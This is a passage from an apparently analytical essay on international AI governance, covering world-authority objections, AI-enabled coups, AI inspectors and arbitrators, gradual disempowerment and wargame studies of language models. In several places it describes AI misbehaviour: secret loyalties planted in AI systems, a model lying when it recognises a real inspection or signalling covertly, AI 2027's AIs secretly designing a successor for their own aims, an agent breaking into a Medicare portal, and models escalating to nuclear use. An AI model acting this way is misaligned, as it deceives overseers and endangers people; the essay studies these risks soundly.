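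There is fairly good evidence that a serious AI accident would lead the two leading powers to share more warnings and perhaps test results, but only weak evidence that they would stop developing their best systems. The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to giving up a decisive technology at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on space-based missile defences, which did not yet exist, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

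## Would a stronger world authority be a danger in itself?

The leading powers have shown little interest in creating a world authority over AI, and many defenders of the present order welcome that reluctance. They fear that a world authority could become a tyranny nobody could escape. They also object that it would take lawmaking away from representatives whom voters can remove, preserve the lead of the countries now ahead, and lack the knowledge to regulate well. These objections mostly concern a body with binding authority, but some also apply to an institution based on consent if its members would find it hard to leave.

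### Tyranny without exit

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to a "universal monarchy" that had absorbed them. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

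Kant's argument that a world despotism would collapse depends partly on the limits of eighteenth-century administration, which left an emperor unable to watch every village in a distant province. AI could read every message sent there, so a modern world despotism might not collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about lasting despotism. His *The totalitarian threat* (2008), as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell to foreign armies or changed when a new leader took over. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China loosened their controls after Stalin and Mao died. To survive, a regime must therefore find successors who still believe in it. It could shield them from foreign ideas, but then its science and economy would fall behind those of its rivals. Caplan called this the totalitarian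 dilemma on the economics site Econlib (2005). A world state would not face it, because it would have no rivals.

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he admitted this was guesswork. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about this one. He also feared any technology that solved the problem of succession. AI might do so, since a system that reliably carried out a dead ruler's wishes would not age or drift from the ruler's aims.

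Nick Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis is one of the main arguments for stronger global governance, lists ways besides winning wars in which rival states limit the damage a bad government can do. People can emigrate, useful inventions can spread from abroad, and a richer neighbour can inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help in a world state that turned bad. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian research organisation, stresses emigration, because people who cannot change a government's policies can at present sometimes leave.

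But rivals don't reliably bring down tyrannies. One family has ruled North Korea for three generations, even though South Korea, just across the border, is far richer. There have been very few totalitarian states, so their history is weak evidence for how long one without rivals would last. Still, removing outside pressure is very unlikely to make a tyranny easier to end.

### A singleton need not be a despotism

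Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, if it coordinates their behaviour closely enough. A singleton could leave people free to pursue very different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

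The distinction shows that a single authority at the top need not be a tyranny, but not how people could remove one that became a tyranny. Even a democratic singleton can, by definition, defeat any challenge to its supremacy. If its rulers stopped holding elections, nobody outside could make them start again. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, writing that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad".

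Most proposed AI institutions would not be singletons. An inspectorate that counted chips could not levy taxes, redraw borders or defeat an army, and member states could expel its inspectors. Certification would leave every state with its own government and its own AI. The proposal closest to a singleton is the international monopoly on advanced AI. Its charter might limit it to research, but it would hold the world's most capable AI, which might one day let it overpower the states that founded it. A monopoly would therefore need physical as well as legal limits on what it could do.

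*Divided control* is one such limit. Suppose five governments each hold a key to the monopoly's computers and decide independently. Each has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 90% chance of supporting a justified emergency order.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% |
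| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring every key would almost eliminate abuse but also block about two in five justified orders. Requiring four looks like a reasonable compromise. But governments would not decide independently. If four of them were allies, an abuse that benefited all four would be much more likely to pass than the table shows, so the choice of keyholders matters a great deal.

An *expiry date* would force members to decide again whether they wanted the institution, but the historical evidence on whether this works is mixed. Some powers have outlasted their deadlines. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, expired in 2002 after fifty years, but a larger organisation took over its work. Expiry can also end a useful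 body, as happened when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

These safeguards answer the objection well for an inspectorate, which would have little power to abuse. They are much less convincing for a world monopoly on advanced AI, because an institution that could overpower its members could also ignore its expiry date. The objection is strongest against a world state with its own armed forces, which few AI proposals call for.

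### Laws made by people whom voters can remove

Even a benevolent world authority could be objectionable, because people have a claim to govern themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gives the official American version of this argument. As MeriTalk reported, he told the Security Council in September 2026 that Americans' own representatives would legislate for them, and added, "You should do the same for your people." Seven months earlier, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) had argued that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He said that some international efforts were purely symbolic and others meant "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

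The political theorist Robert Dahl had made this case more fully in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), arguing that each citizen's influence shrinks as a political community grows. A New Zealander shares a government with about five million people. If everyone alive belonged to a single world electorate, that person's share of the vote would be roughly 1,500 times smaller.

International bodies do not usually hold elections. Voters choose a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate, who helps choose the officials who make the decisions. Dahl pointed out that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in well-run democracies, and he expected them to have even less control over an international organisation. He also doubted that people in very different countries felt enough common identity to accept being outvoted by each other. He thought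 the loss of democracy should count against such organisations, but he did not conclude that countries should leave them.

The Cato Institute adds that voters already know too little about national politics and that a world government would make the problem worse. A French voter would need an opinion on how an AI agency treated factories in Vietnam and laboratories in California.

Critics reply that people are already affected by decisions about AI that they cannot vote on. Australians could not vote on the American test that led an AI agent into their Medicare portal, and foreign users had no say when Washington cut off Anthropic's models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point about companies. He told the Security Council that governments answerable to the public should help make the biggest choices about AI, and that these should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" (Hürriyet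 Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

The American position also has a global aim. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from an American research institute, notes that a July 2025 order on AI exports aims to spread American technology, standards and "governance models" worldwide. Kratsios said in New Delhi that American companies could build infrastructure for partner countries to own and could adapt American models to local languages. That would give a country real control over how it uses AI, but no vote on how an American laboratory trains the next model or whether Washington allows its export.

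National self-government also cannot protect voters from what happens abroad. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone in another country started using AI. American voters cannot remove a foreign official who neglects biosecurity the way they can remove a senator.

This reply shows that the present order often falls short of self-government, but not that a world body would do better, because one country among nearly two hundred may have very little influence. How much the objection matters depends on the subject. Rules on whether schools may use AI tutors, or what a chatbot may say about religion, mostly affect the people who live under them, and nothing is gained by setting them worldwide. A test that could release a dangerous system affects people everywhere, including those whose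 representatives never discussed it. A treaty that a parliament ratifies, and can later leave, preserves most of what Dahl valued. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does not, because a country would still face the threat of force after leaving.

### What people say they want

If the people should decide, it matters whether they want international rules. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Respondents could choose more than one answer on who should regulate it, and about three-quarters supported "international laws and regulation", slightly more than supported regulation by their own government.

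This is good evidence that most people do not object to the idea of international rules, and it counts against the claim that only officials and technology executives want them. But the wording covers everything from a modest treaty on reporting accidents to a global regulator, and it omits drawbacks such as foreign inspectors or the possibility of being outvoted by other countries. People often support a general idea but reject a version with explicit drawbacks. The researchers also recruited respondents through online panels, which in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated city-dwellers. The survey therefore provides little evidence about support for binding authority, and it predates the AI incidents of 2026.

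### Weak states and a permanent lead

*Sovereign equality* gives Belize the same legal standing as the United States. It lets a small state refuse a treaty that its larger neighbours want, and a world authority with binding powers would remove that right. If powerful states wrote the authority's rules, they could also use them to stop other states from catching up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty worries many governments as a precedent. It recognises only states that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967 as nuclear powers. India, which first tested one in 1974, never joined, and Indian officials called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". An AI treaty that let current developers continue and barred newcomers would divide states in a similar way.

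Leaders from developing countries raised related concerns at the UN in September 2026. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as saying that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their receiving standards they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could leave such countries dependent on foreign technology and foreign rules.

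However, both leaders, like other speakers from the Global South, wanted more say in making global rules than they have now. Briceño also thought well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. Their complaint is about who writes the rules, so it supports a fairer institution at least as much as it supports having no institution.

The great powers use the same concern against each other. Kratsios said in New Delhi that focusing on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Both governments have an interest in the outcome,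 since the United States sells AI to developing countries and China wants to escape American export controls.

International rules on AI could make a country's lead permanent or let others catch up, depending on their design. Suppose the leading country trains its models with 1,000 units of compute and a poorer one with 10. If the leading countries bar everyone else from using more than 10, the gap stays at a hundred to one or grows. If a treaty caps every country at 100, the leader has to cut back and the poorer country can increase its compute tenfold to match it, though the leader would still be ahead for a time.

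Defenders of a global institution also propose to share the benefits. One option is *weighted access*, which uses a formula to divide the use of a common AI system among countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has about 1.4% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of the world's economic output. If the formula gave equal weight to population and output, the country would receive about 0.7% of the system's capacity, at least seven times what it would receive based on output alone.

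Weak states can also have a real share of the votes. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, requires a double majority when its council takes a formal vote. The countries in favour must make up 60% of the members and provide 60% of the money, so neither rich nor poor countries can decide alone.

Promises to share benefits have a disappointing record. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an applicant for a mining site in international waters generally identifies two sites of similar value, and an international authority reserves one for itself or for developing countries. The United States never joined, at first because it objected to the terms on seabed mining. COVAX, the scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half, largely because rich countries had bought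 the early supply. Governments might do the same with AI if it became scarce in a crisis.

Poorer countries have good reason to reject a club of leading countries that offers them access to the technology in return for staying behind. They have less reason to reject limits that also bind the leading countries, especially if they get votes as well as access. Sovereign equality lets them refuse bad terms, but it does not give them chips or a say in what the leading countries build.

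### What a central regulator cannot know

A fair and democratic world authority might still regulate badly. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as which machines are idle, and no planner could collect it all in time to use it. Hayek later described competition as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise know.

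The same problem arises in AI safety, because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. Countries that try different approaches can compare the results, which they could not do if a world regulator imposed a single approach on all of them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this tradition. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who worked on AI at the White House later that year, questions why people who value competition elsewhere assume that regulation has to be a government monopoly. He argues that a single regulator would give every profession threatened by AI, from law to medicine, one place to lobby for rules that protect its income, and that it would struggle to keep up with the technology. For example, some rules that used a model's size or training to decide what to regulate missed "reasoning" models,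 which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training.

His alternative would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. An AI developer may choose one of them, which audits the developer every year against its own safety standards.
3. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
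4. If a private regulator is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses this protection.

The last step is meant to keep developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, since one careless company could make the others lose their protection. Ball would deny the commission any general power to make rules, to keep it from expanding its role. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the attack in July 2026.

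Ball designed this for the United States, but he thinks private regulators can work across borders more easily than governments can. He grants that AI might one day become so powerful that it needs a global arrangement, though in 2025 he saw no route to one. He also doubts that anyone could police worldwide limits without surveillance of every use of AI. That doubt applies more to rules on using AI than to limits on training it, which inspectors could partly enforce by counting chips.

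The main reply to Hayek and Ball is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Suppose ten countries each try a different AI policy, and each policy has a 2% chance of going badly wrong. The chance that at least one fails is about 18%. If the damage stays in one country, the experiment is worth having, because the other nine learn what to avoid. If the damage spreads worldwide, everyone faces the 18% risk, compared with 2% under a single, equally safe policy.

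The condition "equally safe" might not hold, because a world regulator that had never tried its policy anywhere might be much more likely to get it wrong. If its chance of disaster were above 18%, ten separate experiments would be safer. A world regulator could also do harm by forbidding too much. If it banned a useful medical model, the ban would cause avoidable deaths in every country instead of just one, and there would be no country where people could see what patients elsewhere were missing.

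The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains why this dispute concerns political liberty as well as regulation. People often defend liberty partly because it promotes technological progress. If progress carries even a small chance of catastrophe, that chance could outweigh large benefits, and the argument would then count against liberty. Someone who values freedom for its own sake would not accept this so easily, but would still have to say how much risk to other people freedom justifies.

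Ball's proposal is weakest here because his main penalty for a lax regulator comes after it has been negligent, and his own example is a model that has already caused a major harm. Penalizing regulators afterwards is a sensible way to deal with fraud or most cyberattacks, but it would be too late for an engineered pandemic. Ball accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technology, so his argument and the reply are largely compatible. States could agree on a few common limits for irreversible errors and leave everything else to competing national or private regulators, though they would still disagree about which errors the limits should cover.

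### The rival danger of a seizure of power

In all four objections, the alternative to a world authority is a world in which power remains divided. AI might end that division even if no treaty creates such an authority. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

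Their argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders and soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

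Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone builds a *secret loyalty* into an AI system, which then appears to serve everyone until it has spread through the army and the government.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

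The paper recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts search for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems so that no one group has sole access. Much of this resembles the separation of powers in a constitution. The paper has no case of such a coup to study, so it gives little basis for estimating how likely one is. But the route it describes requires only that AI become a reliable substitute for human staff, which developers are trying to build.

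A coup in a country without advanced AI would mostly harm that country's own people, but if the country were well ahead of its rivals in AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate other states. This could create the same kind of singleton that opponents of world government fear. Bostrom thought a single agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. He also thought a singleton created beforehand, by agreement, might distribute the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner of a race.

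Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that concentration of power is one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies might be in a position to dominate AI, said that no single nation or actor should do so, as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports.

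A world authority could make this danger smaller or larger. Inspectors who checked whether a government or company was secretly building AI for its own leaders would make a seizure of power harder. A single world AI project would put the most powerful systems in one place, and whoever captured it would face no rival with comparable AI. Suppose that without any agreement there is a 6% chance that some state or company gains lasting control over the rest of the world, and that inspection would cut this to 3%. Judged only by the risk of tyranny, an inspectorate is worth creating unless it has more than a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny itself. That seems unlikely for a body with no army and no advanced AI of its own. A single world project might cut the risk from states and companies further, but for as long as it existed it would have to stop its managers, its host country and its most powerful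 members from taking control of its systems.

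## Should some public decisions pass from humans to machines?

Much of the danger in a world authority comes from the people who would run it, who might abuse their power, favour their own country or react too slowly. Some researchers and politicians therefore want machines to do part of the work. Machines could take at least four roles in government or diplomacy, each leaving humans with a very different amount of control.

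| Role | What the machine does | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Analyses, drafts and recommends | The decision, if they have the time and knowledge to disagree |
| Negotiator | Bargains for one side | The limits of the offer, and the signature |
| Inspector or arbitrator | Finds facts or applies agreed rules for several parties | The rules, the choice of machine and usually the response to its findings |
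| Final decision-maker | Makes decisions that take effect without anyone's approval | At most, the power to change or remove it |

Many officials already use AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. He formally kept full authority to decide, but a chatbot can still influence a decision if it determines which options a leader sees.

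Companies have gone further than governments with AI negotiators. In a Canadian pilot, Walmart let a chatbot bargain with 89 suppliers over discounts and payment terms. The chatbot reached deals with 64% of them, within limits Walmart had set. A treaty is harder to negotiate this way, because a government may not know what it would accept until it has heard the other side's reasons, and a parliament may still have to ratify the result.

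An AI inspector or arbitrator would serve rivals at the same time. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov, Daniel Ramage and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that two rivals could show their secrets to a capable model acting as a trusted third party. The same year, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes.

Proposals to give a machine the final say are rarer. The physicist César Hidalgo suggested in 2018 that each citizen could train a software agent to vote on laws. People would still choose their agents. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes a much stronger version, in which an institution pursues the aims written into it for millions of years. It argues that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Rival powers could use such an institution to enforce a treaty that none of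 them could later break, but people would then decide only once, when they set its aims.

It is unclear how much the public wants machines to make public decisions. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. But in 2024, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to let a chatbot make the decisions got only 327 of about 11,000 votes. Neither result is strong evidence, because the candidate was unusual and survey respondents didn't have to live with what they chose.

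### Events that outrun committees

The simplest argument for delegation is that machines can act faster than people. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall in one important futures market stopped after an exchange's computer automatically paused trading for five seconds, and no committee could have met in time to order that pause. AI agents can also do harm long before anyone notices, as in the Medicare break-in.

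However, people had decided beforehand when the exchange's computer should stop trading, so it did not have to weigh anything, and trading could resume seconds later. OpenAI's new monitor, which pauses a model if nobody checks an alarm in time, works similarly. States could agree that a machine may stop a dangerous training run but only humans may restart it. A mistaken pause would lose a few hours of work. The rule would suit some systems badly, since nobody can safely pause an air-defence network during an attack. An enemy who learned to set off false alarms could also keep a rival's laboratories idle.

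Deciding slowly can be an advantage when an action can't be undone. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, and a system that retaliated automatically would have fired on the United States.

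Some strategists see a benefit in removing people like Petrov from nuclear decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent experiments suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. If no person has to approve a launch, an enemy cannot hope that someone will lose their nerve, but nobody is there to question a faulty satellite warning, as Petrov did.

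Having a human in the chain of command does not guarantee good judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

### An AI that inspects for both sides

Speed is a reason to use machines within one government. Between rival governments, a machine could inspect one side's secrets and then erase its record of them, which no government can do alone. A human inspector who visits a military data centre remembers what was there and reports to someone at home.

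Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and China wants to check an American military site. The inspection might work like this:

1. The governments agree on one question, such as whether the site has carried out a banned run since January, and on three permitted answers: "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".
2. They choose a model that both can examine in full. Each tests it on staged cases, some with a hidden violation and some without.
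3. They install it on a computer that both have inspected, in a sealed room at the site with no connection to the outside. Each compares the model's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the model it tested.
4. American staff give the model the site's logs, code and power records. It may ask for more, and they may supply it or let the model take their refusal into account.
5. The model gives one of the three answers, which both governments see at the same moment.
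6. Both sides watch as technicians destroy the computer's memory.

China would learn almost nothing beyond the answer. A choice among three answers carries less than two bits of information, so quarterly inspections of 50 sites would give China less than 400 bits a year, about one line of text. This limit would hold even if the model were secretly loyal to China, as long as it could not signal in another way, such as by delaying its answer.

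The devices that American, Russian and IAEA experts built to check plutonium containers also gave a pass or fail result. An AI could do the same for vaguer questions. A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact mathematical statement, but an AI could read a laboratory's notes and judge whether its researchers were working on forbidden training methods. That might make the research limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty less intrusive, since no foreign official would have to read the notes.

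A narrow answer protects secrets, but it does not make the answer true. Both governments would have to trust several other things.

| What they must trust | Who suffers if it is false | How they might check |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden loyalty | Either side | Train it jointly, and test it on staged violations |
| The computer is running the model they tested | Either side | Compare fingerprints, and choose parts at random from a common stock |
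| The records are genuine and complete | The inspecting side | Sealed power meters and surprise visits |
| No text in the records can manipulate the model | The inspecting side | Plant misleading messages during testing |
| Only the answer leaves the room | The host | Shield the room, and destroy the memory |

The first condition is the hardest to establish. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A model with hidden loyalties could also pass every staged test and still lie when it recognised a real inspection. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines the worst case, in which American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor that is meant to keep the peace but secretly serves the two AIs'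 own aims. An older, weaker model would reduce this risk but would be easier to fool.

Accidental errors matter too. Suppose the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 2% of innocent sites. If one of 50 sites is cheating, a round of inspections produces on average 0.9 correct accusations and 0.98 false ones, so more than half of all accusations are wrong. Attaching automatic sanctions to such an answer would be reckless, but a "yes" could reasonably trigger a visit by human inspectors, who could look for evidence that both governments can see. People would then decide how to respond.

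### Trials in arbitration and lawmaking

The American Arbitration Association gives its AI arbitrator a similarly limited task. Since November 2025 the system has handled construction disputes that need only documents. It summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both parties have to agree to use it, just as two states have to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

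In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested how a model might behave as a judge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case, which an earlier experiment had given to 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite.

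A machine arbitrator might attract states that fear a biased tribunal, but it could be indifferent to a defendant's story and still favour some countries over others. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. Russia would have good reason to refuse such an arbitrator, and other governments would have reason to test one on disputes with the countries' names swapped.

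In lawmaking, machines have so far mostly written drafts. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Its sponsor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025, under which AI would track the effects of laws and suggest changes to them. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by 70%. In both cases humans kept the final vote or signature. But the councillors in Porto Alegre did not know that ChatGPT had written the ordinance, so they could not take that into account when deciding how carefully to read it.

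### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher worries about such decisions even when they turn out well. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. His argument has three steps:

- A procedure that coerces people is legitimate only if they can take part in it and understand its reasons.
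- Relying on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to take part and understand, because the reasoning may be too complex for anyone to follow.
- Greater reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if it makes them more accurate.

Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. He considers two remedies. Governments could *resist* by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits of using them. Or they could *accommodate* algorithms by adding human review or helping people understand them. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value, since a reviewer who cannot follow an algorithm's reasoning can only approve it or guess.

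One reply is that most citizens cannot follow a central bank's models or a tax code either, yet few consider those illegitimate. Danaher's defenders can answer that a minister or judge can question the central bank's staff and that parliament can replace them. The comparison suggests that understanding a decision matters less than being able to contest it before someone with the authority and knowledge to reverse it.

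The US state of Michigan shows what happens without that safeguard. From 2013 to 2015, a computer system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. A state review of about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. MiDAS was a fairly simple program that no modern AI developer would defend, but the state also took years to find and correct the mistakes, even though it had courts, newspapers and elections.

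Decisions made by an international AI would be harder to contest than those made by a national one. If an AI arbitrator ordered a country to close a data centre, the government would have to explain the order to a parliament that had not chosen the arbitrator and might not be able to examine it. A written explanation from the arbitrator would help only if it gave the real reasons, and language models can produce fluent justifications that do not reflect what caused their answers.

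### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seemed to go furthest when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI minister, Diella, in September 2025. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα: Διόρισε ρομπότ - υπουργό*, a Greek report from the time, he promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. The government gave no details of human oversight.

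Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella, in effect that of an adviser, despite its title of minister. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian report based on the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as denying that Diella had responsibility for governing or taking final decisions. Its job, he said, was to process data and give quick answers. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise reports that the government would not hand procurement to Diella alone.

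Rama argued for it on the grounds that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, which matters in what he calls "a nation of cousins", but the people who build and run a system do have friends. By February 2026, according to Digi24, prosecutors had put the head of the state agency that designed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest on corruption accusations. The wider case included allegations of rigged tenders and of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a bid. These were accusations, not convictions, and Digi24 does not claim that Diella steered any contract. They still undermine the idea that a government can escape corruption by giving its decisions to software, because whoever controls the software could favour a bidder without leaving an obvious trace.

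The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, made a mistake, and suggested it might be the programmer. In a separate dispute, the actress Anila Bisha sued Rama, his cabinet and the agency for using her face and voice for Diella after her contract expired in December 2025, according to Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα*. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd but welcomed a court ruling. In April 2026, Hasanaliaj was still asking in *Albania's AI Turn* who was in charge when algorithms shaped the country's decisions.

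Albania is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can award contracts fairly. Judging this would require published records of which tenders Diella assessed, what it recommended and how often officials overruled it.

### States that stop needing their people

Danaher is concerned about individual decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear the combined effect of many small decisions, each of which may be sensible. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, and even without a single dramatic advance in what AI can do.

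Their argument about states starts from a government's need for people to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Because people can strike, refuse to serve or leave, the government has a reason beyond goodwill to look after them. If AI did most of the work, a state could collect its revenue from AI companies and run its police and army with machines, so it would have less reason to care what its people wanted. Competition would push states in this direction, because one that kept slower human officials might fall behind its rivals.

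In rich democracies, about half of tax revenue comes from income taxes and social-security contributions, which are mostly paid on wages. If wages disappeared, finance ministers would worry much more about AI companies moving abroad than about workers going on strike. Citizens might then lose control of their state even while it remained fully sovereign.

Oil states offer a partial comparison. Several governments that rely on oil revenue tax their people little and give them little say in government. But Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxing its people. Pensioners are another counterexample, because governments court them for their votes even though they do little paid work and no fighting.

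Kulveit and colleagues can fairly answer that Norway still needed Norwegians to run the country, and that pensioners live among relatives who work, police the streets and serve in the army. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all its people at once, so neither example tests the full argument. But both show that votes and courts matter in their own right, and that people could strengthen them while they still have economic power.

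Another objection is that disempowerment might not proceed smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could bring down governments or lead voters to halt the technology long before the state stopped needing its citizens. Disempowerment would then be less likely to happen unnoticed, though a political crisis is not a safe way to prevent it.

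*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for regulation, international coordination and better measurement of human influence. Coordination is relevant to sovereignty because a country that accepts some disadvantage to keep humans in public office will find it easier to continue if its rivals do the same.

### How language models play simulated crises

Some of the best evidence about machine judgement in diplomacy comes from simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that all five escalated early on, to a statistically significant degree. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

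Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

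At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a random "accident" had made a model's choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

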